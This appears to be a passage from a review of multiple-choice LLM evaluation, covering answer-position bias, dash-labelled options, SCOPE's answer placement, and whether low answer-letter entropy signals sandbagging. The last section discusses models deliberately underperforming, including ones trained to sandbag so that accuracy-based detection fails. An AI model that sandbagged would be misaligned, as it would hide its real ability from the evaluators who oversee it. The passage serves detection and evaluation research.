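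This removes the letter from the answer and works for a model that can't follow the format. But it needs access to the model's probabilities, and it partly measures how natural each option sounds. It can also give very different results for a healthy model, as it did for Cloe's teacher on MMLU. It can't prevent a constant answer when the options are the same for every question, which is why BoolQ still needed a guard.

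Nowak and colleagues keep the options in the prompt but replace their letters with identical dashes, and ask the model to repeat the full text of its choice. A small embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers, then finds the option most similar to the reply. The model can therefore reason before answering or change a word or two. In the one case they timed, the procedure took about 3% longer than ordinary answering by letter.

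They tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, moving the correct answer to each position. On average, the variance in accuracy with dashes was 0.33 times the variance with ordinary letter answers. Variance is in squared units, so the standard deviation, which is in percentage points, fell by less, a little over 40%.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. The variance ratio was 0.11 on CommonsenseQA, 0.23 on a set of exam questions in four European languages, 0.33 on ARC and 0.49 on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.99, which is almost no improvement. On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers had moved the correct answers in the prompt's examples along with those in the test, so the dashes helped partly by removing the chance to copy a letter from the examples. GPQA is therefore probably the best guide to how much the dashes would help in a test with ordinary examples.

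Some models lost accuracy after the change. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b's average over the moved positions fell from 54.8% to 42.8%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 74.5% to 67.0%. Gemma-3-12B's rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. It's hard to know how much of a fall comes from removing a shortcut and how much from making the answer harder to give or match.

Nowak and colleagues state that the method doesn't correct position bias. The options still form a list, so a model can still favour the sixth line. An evaluator can use this by counting how often the model chooses each line. Because the options no longer have distinct labels, any remaining pile-up must be related to position or content.

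### SCOPE and the unfavourable layout

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, try to counter the preference for a place directly. They give a model 1,000 null prompts, each asking it to choose among meaningless options, and record how often it picks each position. They then place the correct answer at position i with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

where pᵢ is the model's rate of choosing position i and n is the number of options. Suppose a model picks the four positions at rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The correct answer then goes there on 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the questions. A respondent who ignored the content and picked at the same rates would be right with probability n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), or 19.2%.

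SCOPE also replaces the labels with identical dashes and tends to put the wrong option most similar to the correct one far from it. With four options and the correct answer first, that wrong option comes last about two thirds of the time. In a preliminary experiment, separating the two options made Claude 3 Haiku choose the wrong one less often and Llama-3-8B choose it more often.

Nowak and colleagues object that this approach requires knowing the correct answer beforehand and deliberately puts it where the model is least likely to choose it. (The reference number in that passage belongs to another paper, but the description fits SCOPE.) "Least likely" is a slight exaggeration, since SCOPE still puts some correct answers in favoured positions. The objection is still serious, because moving the correct answers can lower a model's score without any change in its knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues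 put correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

The SCOPE paper defends its method by proving that the probability of a lucky answer under SCOPE cannot exceed 1/n, so anything above 1/n must come from content. The bound is correct if the model's preference on real questions matches its preference on null prompts. But an evaluator can get the same protection by placing the correct answer at each position equally often. A model that ignores the content then scores exactly 1/n, whatever its preference.

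A balanced layout also gives models the same chance of a lucky answer when they choose by position, which SCOPE doesn't. On MMLU, the estimated probability of a lucky answer under SCOPE was 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. If two models with those luck rates both knew 60% of the answers and chose by position on the rest, they would score about 60% and 68% under SCOPE. With a balanced layout, both would score 70%.

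The match with null prompts is also doubtful. The Llama models in Cacioli's study gave only E, only I or a nearly even spread, depending on the wording of the null prompt. An evaluator who measured the wrong preference could easily put the correct answers where they would help the model.

In practice, SCOPE doesn't seem to have lowered scores consistently. Jeong and colleagues asked each question five times and counted how often a model was right. Adding up their counts, six of eight models answered more MMLU questions correctly at least three times out of five under SCOPE than in the ordinary test, and seven of eight answered fewer on CommonsenseQA. What changed more was consistency. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CommonsenseQA, the number of questions it got right all five times rose from 337 to 398 out of 500, while the number it got right at least three times barely moved, from 419 to 417.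 (The text of the paper gives the consistent answers as 96 and 104, which contradicts its own table.)

When they removed the labels and shuffled the options, four models scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU. They take this as the models' true level of knowledge, but a grading error seems more likely, such as comparing the answers with the options' old positions. The same models did far better with either change alone, and SCOPE itself combines unlabelled options with a new order without pushing scores down to chance.

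Spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters is the better default for measuring ability. SCOPE is more useful as a stress test of how much a model's preference for certain letters can make it miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

### Is low entropy a sign of sandbagging?

Cacioli calls response-position entropy a promising sign of the kind of sandbagging seen in Llama-3-8B. Its main advantage is that the evaluator needs only the model's answers, and so can calculate it for old results without rerunning the model. Other methods that Cacioli reviews need more access, such as adding random noise to a model's weights to see whether hidden ability appears, or training probes on its internal activations.

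Entropy also measures how evenly a model spreads its answers across the letters, which accuracy doesn't. Cacioli cites an auditing game in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. Methods based on accuracy failed because the sandbagging models scored like weaker models. An evaluator could still notice answers concentrated on one letter in such a case, though Cacioli didn't test models from that game.

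The screen's false-positive rate is unknown, and if sandbagging is rare, even a fairly accurate screen would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in 100 sandbags and that the screen flags every sandbagger and 5% of the other models. Of 1,000 models, it would flag 10 sandbaggers and about 50 honest models, so only one alarm in six would be right. Cacioli's four null-prompt sheets with real options are far too few to rule out a 5% false-positive rate.

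Weak and damaged models can cause false alarms because they can fall back on one letter even when performing as well as they can. Cloe would fail the screen, and so presumably would some of the small models that picked a single letter in the French regional test. Comparing a model with its own baseline helps only if its baseline answers have a normal spread. Even then, a difference shows only that the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which a confusing instruction could also do. A normal spread is no evidence of full effort, since underperformance based on the content of the questions need not concentrate the answers on one letter.

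Low entropy in a model's answer letters is a good reason to distrust its score, but only weak evidence of sandbagging. If no prompt told the model to underperform, the evaluator has to look for the cause, starting with the instructions and the script that reads the answers.
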